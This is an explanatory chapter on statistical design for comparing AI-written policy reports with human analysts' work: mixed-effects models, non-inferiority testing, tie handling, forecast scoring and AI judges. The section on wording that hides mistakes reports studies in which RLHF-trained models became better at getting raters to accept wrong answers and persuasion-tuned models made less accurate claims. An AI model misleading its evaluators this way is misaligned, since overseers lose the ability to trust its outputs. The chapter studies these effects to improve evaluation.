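The problem has since turned up in other data. *Who and What?* (2026) reran an earlier analysis of POPQUORN, a collection of human ratings, which had allowed for differences between items but not between raters. Once the model allowed for both, every significant effect disappeared. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeatedly resampled a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had all rated for safety. In one comparison with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored the fact that the same people rated many conversations, and 0.045 when they took it into account. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none.)

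### Choosing a model

The simplest remedy is to average the three raters' scores within each pair, so that the study analyses 40 differences instead of 120 judgments. Kim and colleagues compared AI and human reviews this way, averaging by paper, and then checked the result with a more elaborate model. Averaging by pair accounts for the dependence among ratings of the same question, but ratings by the same rater remain dependent across questions.

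Researchers can also average by rater, as *MedCaseAgent* (2026) does for an AI system that writes reports on rare diseases. Each of 32 clinicians tried to pick out the AI report in five pairs, and the main result is the number of clinicians who were right at most three times. This avoids treating the 160 answers as independent, but five pairs are too few to measure one clinician's ability precisely. A clinician who could spot the AI report 70% of the time would still get three or fewer right in almost half of such tests.

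A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of grouping at once. In the running example, it could take this form:

analyst's score − AI score = average lead + question effect + rater effect + remainder

The study is designed to estimate the average lead. The question effect lets the analysts' lead vary between questions, and the rater effect lets it vary between raters. Both are random effects, meaning that the model treats these 40 questions and 12 raters as samples from larger populations. The model needs no separate term for a rater's strictness, because strictness lowers both scores and cancels out in the difference.

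Some mixed-effects models account for how strictly each rater scores, but not for how much each rater favors AI or human writing. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026), which compared AI and clinicians' advice on diabetes, used random effects for the case and for each rater's general level of scoring. This approach is much better than ignoring the raters, but it assumes that they all favor the AI answers to the same degree. Steen and Markert advise letting that preference vary between raters as well.

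Treating the questions as a sample from a larger population of similar questions makes the confidence interval wider. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish an AI model's accuracy on the test questions from its accuracy on that larger population. According to NIST, the US standards agency that published their work, two models can differ significantly on the test questions without differing significantly on the larger population. The wider interval is appropriate for an official who will ask about next year's policies, because those questions won't be in the test.

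The appropriate statistical model depends on the response format. The talk *Analyzing LLM Evaluations* recommends logistic regression for pass-or-fail answers, ordinal models for scales and the Bradley-Terry model for rankings.

An ordinal model doesn't assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. It imagines a continuous quality behind the scores, with a threshold between each score and the next. In simplified form, Steen and Markert's version is:

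log-odds of a score of c or less = threshold for c − (writer + question + rater)

In an ordinal model, a better writer lowers the odds of every low score. The result is in log-odds, which are hard to compare with a margin of half a point. The running example therefore uses differences in points for its main result and an ordinal model as a check.

The Bradley-Terry model gives every writer a strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both. If the AI system beats one analyst in 65% of comparisons, and that analyst beats a second in 60%, the model predicts that the AI system will beat the second analyst in about 74%. The model is therefore useful when some pairs of writers have not been compared directly. With only two writers, its predictions are just the share of comparisons each has won. The model assumes all writers fit on a single scale. This assumption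 fails if the AI system beats one analyst on clarity but loses to a weaker one on reasoning. The basic version treats comparisons as independent, so it needs the same random effects for questions and raters.

### Testing non-inferiority

Axelsson points out that a small study can miss a real difference. Suppose the score differences between the analysts' reports and the AI reports have a standard deviation of 0.78 points across questions. With ten pairs, an average difference of half a point in the analysts' favour would not be significant in an ordinary test.

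Medical studies of AI summaries often rely on non-significant differences. The Dutch study of discharge summaries set out to show that the AI and physician versions were clinically equivalent, but it called their quality comparable because a test found no significant difference in total scores (p = 0.34). Showing equivalence requires comparing the confidence interval for the difference in average scores with an equivalence margin. Another Dutch study, *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries*, describes its design as non-inferiority, but its abstract gives no margin and relies on non-significant differences in a sample of 50 patient records.

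Drug regulators demand more. The European Medicines Agency requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie on the right side of the margin. The margin needs both a clinical and a statistical justification, and the agency says that no single rule can supply it. (A draft replacement for this guidance, the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), was open for comment until May 2026.)

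*DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026), which applies non-inferiority testing to an AI system, describes the CAP-IT trial as a typical medical example. The trial tested lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia, and allowed them to be worse by up to eight percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −3.8 to 3.9. The whole interval was below the eight-point limit, so the trial demonstrated non-inferiority. A 95% interval would have been about −4.5 to 4.7, which also meets the European agency's stricter standard.

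Margins for quality scores are harder to justify, because half a point on a rubric has no obvious meaning. *CrownGen* (2025) compared AI-assisted dental crown designs with experts' manual designs, using a margin of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 3, or 5% of the range. The running example's margin of half a point is 12.5% of its range. Under that example's weights, an AI report could lose a full point on nearly three of the five main criteria and still be within the margin.

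That margin is generous, so the AI reports must also average within half a point of the human-written reports on the three criteria for analytic quality. Otherwise, clear prose could make up for poor arguments. The designers also check the margin against the raters' "accept or revise" answers in the pilot. If reports that score half a point lower are much more likely to be rated "revise", the designers reduce the margin before the main study.

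Differences in the raters' preferences can change the result. In the first section's example, the analysts led by 0.2 points and the confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.45, which was within the margin. That interval is consistent with 40 pairs and the standard deviation of 0.78, but it ignores differences in the raters' preferences. If those preferences have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the interval widens to about −0.13 to 0.53, and the study no longer shows non-inferiority for other raters like these.

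The next table gives the approximate chance that the study will show non-inferiority on the total score.

| Analysts' true lead | All raters lean the same way | Leanings vary by 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 84% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.2 | 66% | 42% |

Forty questions and 12 raters are therefore enough if the AI reports are as good as the analysts', but probably not if they are slightly worse. Using 24 raters for the same 120 judgments, with five pairs each, would raise the 84% to about 93%. Steen and Markert's simulations show the same advantage of spreading judgments over more people. However, training the 12 extra raters would cost over $19,000.

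### Ties and multiple criteria

Researchers can report very different headline results from the same preferences. Suppose raters prefer the AI report in 30 of the 120 judgments, prefer the analyst's in 42 and rate the two equally in 48.

| How the study counts ties | Result for the AI reports |
|---|---|
| As judgments that the AI report did not win | Preferred in 25% |
| Left out | Preferred in 42% |
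| As half a win each | Win share of 45% |
| As judgments that the AI report did not lose | At least as good in 65% |

All four figures are correct, and a company selling the system might well choose the last. Counting each tie as half a win for each report uses all the judgments and favors neither side, but it treats a cautious rater's "equal" the same as a firm belief that the reports match. Publishing the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate the other figures.

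Testing several criteria makes it more likely that a study will find a difference by chance. If a study tested six criteria separately, and the reports were equally good on all of them, the chance of at least one false difference at the 5% level would be 26%, assuming independent tests. One solution is to divide the significance level by the number of tests, so that each has to reach 0.8%. Another is to choose one main result in advance and treat the others as exploratory. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which compared AI models' answers with advice from Reddit users, treated comparisons on outcomes such as warmth and clarity as exploratory, reporting uncorrected p-values and presenting the findings as ideas for later research.

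No correction for multiple testing is needed when the AI reports have to pass every test, as with the two half-point conditions, because passing one test by chance is not enough to support the claim.

Researchers should still report every criterion. Using their more elaborate model, for example, Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the top-rated human reviewers but were less often factually correct. An editor would want to know both. In the running example, researchers should also count fatal errors separately. Each one can cut a report's total from about 4 to 1, so two extra fatal errors among the 40 AI reports would lower their average by 0.15 points.

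### Fixing the plan and reporting disagreement

Researchers have to choose the statistical model and the treatment of ties in advance, like the weights and the rules for excluding raters. If they preregister the plan in a dated public record before any ratings arrive, outsiders can check whether they followed it. The protocol for the Dutch discharge summary study was registered in November 2023, but in a hospital registry that outsiders can't see.

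A plan should explain the sample size too. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting studies in which people rate computer-written text, asks for the number and type of raters and for a power calculation, with a link to the script that produced it. These are the main entries in the running example's plan:

| Choice | Decision |
|---|---|
| Main result | The analysts' average lead on the weighted total, from a mixed-effects model with random effects for questions and raters |
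| Non-inferiority | The 95% interval stays below 0.5 points, both for the total and for analytic quality |
| Preferences | Ties count as half a win each, and the study publishes all three counts |
| Single criteria | Estimates with confidence intervals, labeled exploratory |
| Checks | An ordinal model, and a simple analysis of 40 averages |
| Sample size | 40 questions, with no additions after anyone has seen the scores |

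Detecting a 65% preference would require 51 questions. The study keeps 40 because preference is not its main claim and the 11 extra reference reports would take 440 hours to write.

An average difference of zero could mean that the AI reports match the analysts' on every question, or that they score a point higher on the 20 economic and energy questions and a point lower on the 20 health and social ones. In the second case, an official in the health ministry should not rely on them. The study therefore publishes the difference for each question as well as the average.

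The study does the same for each rater, without names. If ten raters see little difference and two strongly dislike the AI reports, the written reasons from those two may show whether they found a fault that the others missed. The study also publishes the ICC for each criterion, so readers can see whether a small gap in reasoning scores comes from raters who agree or from an average of conflicting opinions.

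## How can analysis be judged when nobody knows the right answer?

Suppose all three raters give the AI report on battery subsidies a 4 for accuracy because they have read the optimistic industry forecast the report relies on. If the forecast is wrong, the raters are all mistaken even though they agree. Their scores are reliable but lack validity, which is how well scores reflect what the researchers want to measure, in this case whether the analysis is correct.

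Reliability limits how valid scores can be but doesn't guarantee that they are valid. The correlation between scores and the true quality of the reports cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. The three-rater average in Marcoci and colleagues' experiment had a reliability of 0.608, so its correlation with true quality could be at most 0.78. The real correlation could be far lower, and researchers would need evidence from outside the ratings to find out, because more data on agreement would not reveal it.

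### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

Two linked studies from Stanford show how far expert ratings can mislead. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) paid 49 language technology researchers $300 each to write up one research idea. An AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 rough ideas on each of seven topics, removed duplicates and ranked the rest. Every human idea had an AI counterpart on the same topic. All the proposals followed one template, and an AI model rewrote them in one style. In a small test afterwards, experts could only guess which proposals were AI-generated.

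Seventy-nine experts then wrote 298 blind reviews. They rated the AI ideas significantly more novel but slightly less feasible than the human ones. The study had expert raters, matched topics and effective blinding, but the reviewers were still predicting how well an idea would work.

For the follow-up, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each chose preferred topics and then received an idea at random, 19 of them human and 24 AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the choice of data, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts wrote 181 blind reviews of the papers and code. These are the average scores from 1 to 10:

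| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Effectiveness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, before | 4.91 | 4.40 | 4.83 | 4.60 |
| AI, before | 5.78 | 5.65 | 6.00 | 5.38 |
| Human, after | 4.90 | 4.48 | 4.78 | 3.97 |
| AI, after | 4.73 | 3.90 | 4.13 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. The AI ideas started ahead on every measure and ended behind, but the final gap was not significant on any of them. Treating each of the 181 reviews as a separate observation makes the gap significant on three measures, but this is a mistake because each project had four or five reviews. The data therefore show that experts had overrated the AI ideas more than the human ideas, but not that the AI ideas were worse.

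The scores before and after were also only weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative. Experts who saw only the proposals were thus poor at predicting which projects would later impress other experts.

The people doing the work do not appear to have caused the drop. Those given human ideas spent more time on their projects, an average of 112.6 hours compared with 93.7 for those given AI ideas. But reviewers found both sets of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas (6.48 and 6.42 out of 10) and gave the code the same average score. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the study's reasoning, also rules out changes by these researchers as the cause and attributes the gap to the ideas and the judges. Si and colleagues point out that reviewers can consider experimental results when a project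 is finished, but often have to speculate when judging a proposal.

The second-round reviews are better informed, but they are still opinions, not ground truth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the ideas that AI produces now. The lesson about raters is less dated, and it applies to policy recommendations, which are also plans that nobody has carried out. Raters will be tempted to reward recommendations that sound original.

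Raters who judge texts one at a time can also miss repetition. Only about 5% of the AI system's rough ideas remained after Si and colleagues removed near-duplicates. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) therefore compares the whole range of AI ideas with the range in human-written papers. If an AI system recommended a pilot scheme with a review after three years in 30 of 40 policy reports, each report might look sensible to its raters, and someone would have to read all 40 recommendations together to notice the repetition.

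### Wording that hides mistakes

Earlier research suggests that assertive wording is one reason ratings go wrong. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had AI models write more or less assertively. Crowd workers tended to miss more factual errors in the assertive text.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. Participants had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. After the training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long texts and 18 for programming problems.

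*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) later found a similar trade-off in conversation. In its experiments with nearly 77,000 people, the training and prompting methods that made AI models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

None of these studies tested long reports, and raters in the running example have 70 minutes to check each pair. The concern still applies, because developers train AI models partly on human approval. Measuring quality by human approval may therefore favor the AI system over the analysts.

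### Which parts of a report can anyone check?

A report on battery subsidies contains several kinds of statement, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Part | Example | Check | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited fact | Battery prices fell by 20% last year | Open the source | Now |
| Calculation | $2 billion for 8,000 jobs is $250,000 per job | Redo it | Now |
| Inference | Cheaper batteries will attract car factories | Ask whether the evidence supports the step | Now, in part |
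| Forecast | There is a 60% chance of retaliatory tariffs within a year | See what happens | In a year |
| Judgment of importance | Retaliation matters more than a shortage of engineers | Compare the views of several experts | Never fully |
| Recommendation | Subsidize for five years and then stop | Follow the results if the official agrees | Never fully |

It remains uncertain whether a recommendation was right, even after an official has acted on it. If the government subsidizes batteries and the industry grows, nobody can observe how much it would have grown without the subsidy. This makes it difficult for a study to judge reports, because a report may contain 200 facts and one recommendation, and the official needs the recommendation most.

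### Checks that researchers can make straight away

The most direct check is to compare claims with their sources. Researchers draw a random sample of cited statements, open each source and record whether it supports the statement. If the sources do not support three of 30 sampled statements in the battery report, the estimated error rate is 10%.

Two people who check a report separately can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six are the same. The second person found half of the first person's errors, so a reasonable guess is that the second person's 10 errors are half of the total, which would be 20. Together they found 16, so about four remain. This estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everybody to see. Source checks can't show that a report is balanced, because a writer can quote 30 correct facts and leave out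 the evidence against the recommendation.

Someone needs to redo the calculations, and for now a person should lead that work. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of team that assessed whether published results in quantitative social science were reproducible. Teams led by AI did worse than teams of people assisted by AI, and the assisted teams did no better than teams of people alone.

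To score the reasoning, raters list the steps that lead to the main recommendation and ask whether each follows from the one before, assuming that the facts are right. For example, a writer may calculate that subsidies cost $250,000 per job and retraining costs $60,000, then recommend subsidies because they are the cheapest way to create jobs. A rater can see that this is wrong without knowing the subject. But this check would miss a false premise. It can also lower the scores of writers who show their reasoning. Marcoci and colleagues' raters complained that a writer who gave a probability without any explanation could score better than one who explained it badly.

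Planting known flaws measures the raters themselves. An assistant inserts errors into copies of both reports, such as a changed figure or a conclusion that the evidence contradicts, and counts how many the raters find. Wu and colleagues apply a related idea to AI judges, using controlled revisions of reports. The results can correct a misleading tie. Here are some invented figures:

| | Analysts' reports | AI reports |
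|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws that raters found | 21 of 30 (70%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Genuine flaws that raters found | 4 | 4 |
| Estimated number of genuine flaws | About 6 | 10 |

The raters found four genuine flaws in each set of reports, but the AI reports probably contain more, because their style seems to make errors harder to spot. Correcting the counts for this assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as genuine ones. That is often doubtful, because a genuine misunderstanding tends to run through the whole argument, while an assistant planting a flaw usually changes a sentence or two.

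Researchers can also have one critic write the three most serious objections to each report, with evidence, and a second person answer them before the raters score the reports. A critic of the battery report might notice that the report's count of 8,000 jobs includes builders who will leave once the factory opens. Raters who wouldn't have thought of this themselves can check it in a few minutes.

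This helps most when objections are easy to verify. If the critic and the defender disagree about the economics of trade, the rater may side with the better writer. Critics also find it easier to attack precise claims, such as a cost estimate for every option, than vague ones, such as a statement that the costs are "manageable". Raters should therefore treat vagueness as a fault in its own right.

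### Scoring forecasts

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an analyst gives retaliatory tariffs a 70% chance and they are imposed, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If they aren't, it is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time.

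The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. Suppose that a writer makes ten forecasts and eight of the events happen:

| Probability given each time | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.25 |

A writer who thinks an event is 80% likely does best by saying 80%, since both overconfidence and excessive caution lower the score. For a fair comparison, the analyst and the AI system have to forecast the same events, because otherwise either could choose easy ones. The events also need definitions exact enough to score, such as "the EU will announce a tariff on these batteries by December 31" rather than "tensions will rise."

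The main weakness of scoring forecasts is that luck affects the results. Suppose each event has an 80% chance of happening, and one writer forecasts 80% while another forecasts 70%. The first writer's expected advantage is only 0.01 points per forecast, so a study would need about 500 independent forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the second writer forecast 60%, about 125 would be enough. Forecasts in the same report are rarely independent, because one surprise in the battery market can make several of them wrong. Good forecasts also don't guarantee a good recommendation, because the events that can be scored within a year may not be the ones that matter most to the official.

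Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by asking about events that have already happened. For example, they might ask the AI system to write as if it were January about a subsidy that the government decided on in June, then compare its forecasts with those in an analyst's report from that January. As with reference reports, information may leak to the system through its training data or the web, where an old page may have a later update at the top. Researchers can restrict the search to saved copies of pages and choose events that happened after the end of the training data. They can also ask the system for the outcomes without giving it any sources. If it is right 95% of the time about events that experts found hard to predict, the outcomes were probably in its training data.

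Researchers can test a recent model only on the few months of events since its training data ended, and the developer may not know exactly what that data included. Knowing the outcome can also bias raters. If they know that the government ended a subsidy, they may find the report that predicted this better argued than they would have before the decision. Researchers should therefore use questions with known outcomes to score forecasts, but should not give those questions to raters.

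### Better decisions and more careful panels

Officials read reports to make decisions, so another approach is to test the decisions. Researchers randomly give each official either the analyst's report or the AI report, then ask questions whose answers outside experts have agreed on, such as which option is cheapest if battery prices fall by another third. If the analyst's readers average 7.1 correct answers out of ten and the AI system's readers average 6.5, and chance doesn't explain the gap, the analyst's report has informed its readers better. The officials should also say how sure they are, because a persuasive report may make them more confident without making them right more often.

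This only shifts the problem of ground truth. Experts can agree on the cheapest option but may not agree on whether to subsidize batteries at all. The test also needs many readers for each pair of reports, and many pairs, so that the result applies to more than one subject.

Reciprocal scoring is meant for questions that no event will settle. It rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of skilled forecasters will say. When Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tried the method on questions that did have answers, in *Reciprocal Scoring*, forecasters rewarded this way were about as accurate as those rewarded for predicting the outcomes.

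In a comparison of reports, raters could earn rewards for accurately predicting the verdict of a panel that spends two days on each pair. Suppose a rater likes the AI report's reasoning and would give it a 4, but predicts a 3 because they suspect careful readers would find a gap. If the panel's average is 3.2, the rater is off by 0.2 points, whereas a prediction of 4 would have been off by 0.8 and earned less. This gives raters a reason to set aside personal taste and look for problems that a longer check would reveal.

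Reciprocal scoring also gives raters a reason to keep unusual insights to themselves. If only one rater understands why a subsidy would fail, that rater will lose money by marking the report down unless the panel also notices the problem. If the panel shares the raters' mistakes, everyone can score well while being wrong. Because the method makes raters approximate the panel's more careful judgment, it is only as valid as that judgment.

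### How METR handled work that is hard to score

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, faced the same problem in November 2026. It gives AI models tasks that people have completed, and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models are improving quickly at work relevant to AI research. But research also requires judgment, so METR included tasks that software can't easily score.

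In one task, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Results on checkable tasks alone would have given too favorable a picture of the models' judgment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly warns that the faster progress it finds is mostly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models.

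Asking the intended users is a sensible way to judge test designs. The score of zero is more believable because polished writing, if it had swayed METR's researchers, would have inflated their ratings. But they could have been too harsh on unfamiliar ideas, and nobody knows how well a test works until somebody runs it. To judge how bad a score of zero is, we would also need to know how many designs by human colleagues the same researchers would have called useful.

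### Do good reasoning standards make analysis more accurate?

When nobody knows the right answer, many organizations judge how analysts work, as the US intelligence community does with its tradecraft standards. Supporters can argue that good reasoning is the best available sign of a good report. Raters can assess reasoning as soon as they receive a report, for recommendations as well as forecasts, and without rewarding a careless writer for a lucky guess.

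Tetlock and Mellers (2011) objected in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* that following such standards may not make analysts' estimates more accurate. Guidelines can encourage symbolic compliance, in which analysts do what protects them from blame. For example, an analyst who has already reached a conclusion might add a paragraph on alternatives, which would satisfy the standard without affecting the analysis. Tetlock and Mellers wanted agencies to measure accuracy and use it to test their methods of selecting, training and rewarding analysts.

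Research that both of them took part in gives the supporters some evidence. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) taught forecasters a set of reasoning principles in less than an hour. Over four years of forecasting tournaments, the trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6–11% better than an untrained group's. Teaching people to reason well can therefore improve their accuracy, but this doesn't show that raters can pick out the more accurate of two finished reports from the written reasoning.

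The reasoning shown in a report is probably weaker evidence of accuracy when the report is written by AI. A human analyst who sets out the best arguments against a recommendation has usually had to think them through, which makes errors less likely. An AI system may include those arguments only because its instructions ask for them.

Researchers can test whether ratings of reasoning are trustworthy by also scoring the reports' forecasts. The ratings deserve more trust if reports rated higher for reasoning also have better forecasts, both among the AI reports and among the analysts' reports. A single study will seldom be enough to establish this. With 40 AI reports and a correlation of 0.3, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.01 to 0.56, which includes zero.

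On the present evidence, reasoning standards are worth using, because forecasts can't be scored until their outcomes are known and cover only part of a report. But Tetlock and Mellers are right that a high reasoning score is not evidence of accuracy until somebody has checked whether higher scores go with greater accuracy.

### The checks in the running example

The study of 40 policy questions keeps its ratings as the main result and adds four checks. The last column describes results that would limit what the study can claim. The researchers set these limits in the plan before they see any ratings.

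| Check | Procedure | Result that limits the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and calculations | Assistants check 30 random cited statements in each report and redo the calculations behind its recommendation | The AI reports' error rate is more than two percentage points higher |
| Planted flaws | Six new raters judge copies of eight pairs, with four flaws in each report | Raters find clearly fewer of the flaws in AI reports |
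| Careful panel | Two specialists spend two days on each of the same eight pairs, in the original versions | Compared with the raters' scores, the panel's scores shift toward the analysts by more than half a point |
| Forecasts | Both writers give probabilities for the same five events per question, which come due within 12 months | The AI system's Brier score is significantly worse |

Checking 2,400 statements at two minutes each takes 80 hours, not counting the calculations. The 24 judgments of planted flaws take 72 hours, and the panel's work takes 256 hours. At the raters' rate of $90 an hour, the new raters and the panel cost about $30,000 in total. The specialists on the panel also read all 40 AI recommendations together to look for repetition.

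An outside expert defines the five events for each question before anyone writes. For the battery question, one event could be a new tariff and another the opening of a planned factory. The writers put their probabilities on a separate sheet, which the raters don't see. With 200 forecasts from each side, the study can reveal a large difference in skill but not a small one, so similar Brier scores would not prove that the AI system forecasts as well as the analysts.

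The study leaves out critics because their skill would also affect the scores. It leaves out old questions because the researchers can't be sure what the AI system remembers. It also leaves out a test of officials' decisions, which would need hundreds of officials. Raters give their own opinions rather than predicting the panel's scores, so that the researchers can measure how far those opinions differ from the panel's.

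The first publication describes the AI reports as non-inferior "in the raters' judgment" if they meet the two half-point conditions. The forecasts can be checked a year later. If the AI system's forecasts are significantly worse, the researchers publish a correction advising officials not to rely on its reports for decisions that depend on prediction, including the one about battery subsidies.

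## Can an AI model replace the human raters?

The running example pays its 12 raters about $63,000. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports an average cost of 13 cents per query for an AI judge that scores research reports. At that price, a study could afford thousands of questions. But nearly all the evidence that AI judges agree with people comes from comparing AI reports with each other, and a study like the running example needs a judge that compares AI reports fairly with human ones.

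### How researchers set up an AI judge

The researcher gives a model a prompt with the question, one or two reports, the criteria and the required answer format. *TrustJudge* (2025) includes a prompt that instructs the model to compare two answers impartially, consider qualities such as accuracy, depth and level of detail, explain its comparison briefly, and end with A, B or C, where C means a tie. The prompt also instructs the model to ignore the answers' order and length. Ignoring length may conflict with rewarding detail, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

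An AI judge can use the same rubric as human raters, and a good rubric takes just as much work to write. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (Okada, Oba and Yanai, 2026) describes a checklist for an AI judge of reports on cybersecurity alerts. The researchers found the published guidelines too abstract, so they also interviewed 15 practitioners about what makes a report useful and based the checklist on both.

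Researchers should show the judge each pair twice, once in each order. They can then count a win only if the same report wins both times, as King and Worthington did with GPT-5.5, or average the two results. They should also repeat the whole procedure, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. In a pilot by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict (a win for one report or a tie) in 94% of repeated comparisons, and the same verdict with the same strength in 85%. Repetition reduces this random variation but not the model's consistent errors, so ten runs of one model are more like one rater answering ten times than like ten raters.

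### DeepResearch Bench's relative score

DeepResearch Bench has 100 research tasks. For each one, the judge model sets weights for comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability, and writes detailed criteria for each. It then scores two reports on those criteria, the one being tested (the target) and a fixed reference. The final score is:

target / (target + reference)

If the target gets 7.2 points and the reference 8.0, the result is 7.2 / (7.2 + 8.0), or 47.4%. Two reports with equal points get 50% each. The formula narrows the differences between scores, so a target with half the reference's points still gets 33%. Du and colleagues chose a relative score because AI judges tended to give every report high marks when they scored each one on its own.

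Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research, rather than a human, wrote the benchmark's reference reports in or before April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the original judge. In the first results, the same Google agent scored highest at 48.9%, ahead of OpenAI's agent at 47.0%. A score of 50% therefore means that the model behind Google's agent rated a report as equal to that agent's work from early 2025, but it doesn't show how the report compares with a professional's.

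Du and colleagues compared the judge with three experts, who scored four agents' reports on each of 50 Chinese-language tasks. The judge agreed with the experts about which of two reports was better 71.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 68.4% of the time.

The judge may have been more accurate than an expert, but agreement between experts is a lower standard than it looks, because experts make mistakes too. Suppose that each expert picks the better report 80% of the time and that mistakes are independent. Two experts will then agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while a judge that never made a mistake would agree with an expert 80% of the time. On these assumptions, a judge with 71.3% agreement is right about 86% of the time. But if length or polish misleads both the judge and the experts, they will agree more often without the judge being more accurate.

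According to its project page, *DeepResearch Bench* replaced its judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-5.5 in May 2026 because Google was withdrawing the older model. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts 73.0% of the time, compared with 71.3% and 71.0% for two other new models. The team gave the new judge a separate leaderboard because scores from different judges are not comparable. Any study that uses a commercial model as its judge runs the same risk of losing it.

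### Does the judge notice when a report gets better?

Wu and colleagues' benchmark, CompareDR, has 40 tasks and 360 reports by nine AI systems. Its judge scores each report alone on some criteria and compares pairs of reports on others. To compare content, the judge finds the passages where the two reports differ and can check important claims on the web.

With GPT-5.5 as the model, this method matched the preferences of a single reviewer, who was on the project team, on 69 of 80 pairs (86.25%). A much simpler prompt that just gave GPT-5.5 both reports matched 67, and the difference of two pairs could easily be due to chance. Agreement was 79% on reasoning but only 59% on evidence.

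The reviewer rated seven pairs as equal, but the judge rated none of those seven as equal. This is a serious weakness for a non-inferiority study, in which many pairs may be close.

Wu and colleagues also ran a revision test. They produced three new versions of one report per task: one better, one worse, and one different but equally good. Three people reviewed the editing plans, an AI model carried them out, and people confirmed the results. The judge then had to identify each type of revision. One score was missing for one of the methods tested, which left 119 revisions.

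| Effect of the revision | Recognized by the full method | Recognized by scoring each report alone |
|---|---|---|
| Better | 32 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| Worse | 19 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Equally good | 26 of 39 | 29 of 39 |
| **Macro-F1** | **64.2%** | **37.8%** |

The F1 score for each kind of revision combines the share of those revisions that the judge labeled correctly with the share of times the judge was correct when it used that label. Macro-F1 is the average of the three F1 scores, and random guessing would give about 33%.

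Such a test can show whether the judge's score follows quality, which agreement with people can't. Two AI systems' reports differ in many ways at once, so a judge and a reviewer can agree because both score the longer report higher. A revision changes only selected parts of one report, and reviewers have judged whether those changes make it better or worse. Their judgment is still an opinion, but assessing specific changes is easier than comparing two whole reports.

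Comparing reports worked better than scoring them separately in this test, but it still missed 21 of the 40 revisions that made a report worse. It would probably do worse on new revisions, because the researchers chose the cut-off between "different" and "equally good" using the same 119 revisions. Those revisions mostly changed analysis and presentation and kept the facts, so the test provides little evidence about whether the judge would notice a false figure. The judge was a DeepSeek model, and GPT-5.5 might do better or worse.

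### Order, length and citations

The order of the reports still affects recent models' verdicts, though some models much less than others. On 20 of Wu and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.5 changed its choice in 6.3% of comparisons when the reports swapped places, compared with 13.0% for a DeepSeek model and 15.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the earlier pilot, Gemini reversed its verdict on readability 20 times, each time choosing whichever report came first. Judging each pair in both orders cancels this preference on average, and counting the reversals shows how many verdicts are unreliable.

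Length and fluency are harder to control for, because researchers can't swap them between reports and because they may reflect real quality. A report on battery subsidies may be longer because it covers retaliation by trading partners, or because it repeats its explanation of how batteries work. Researchers can test whether length alone raises the judge's score by adding true but useless paragraphs to a report.

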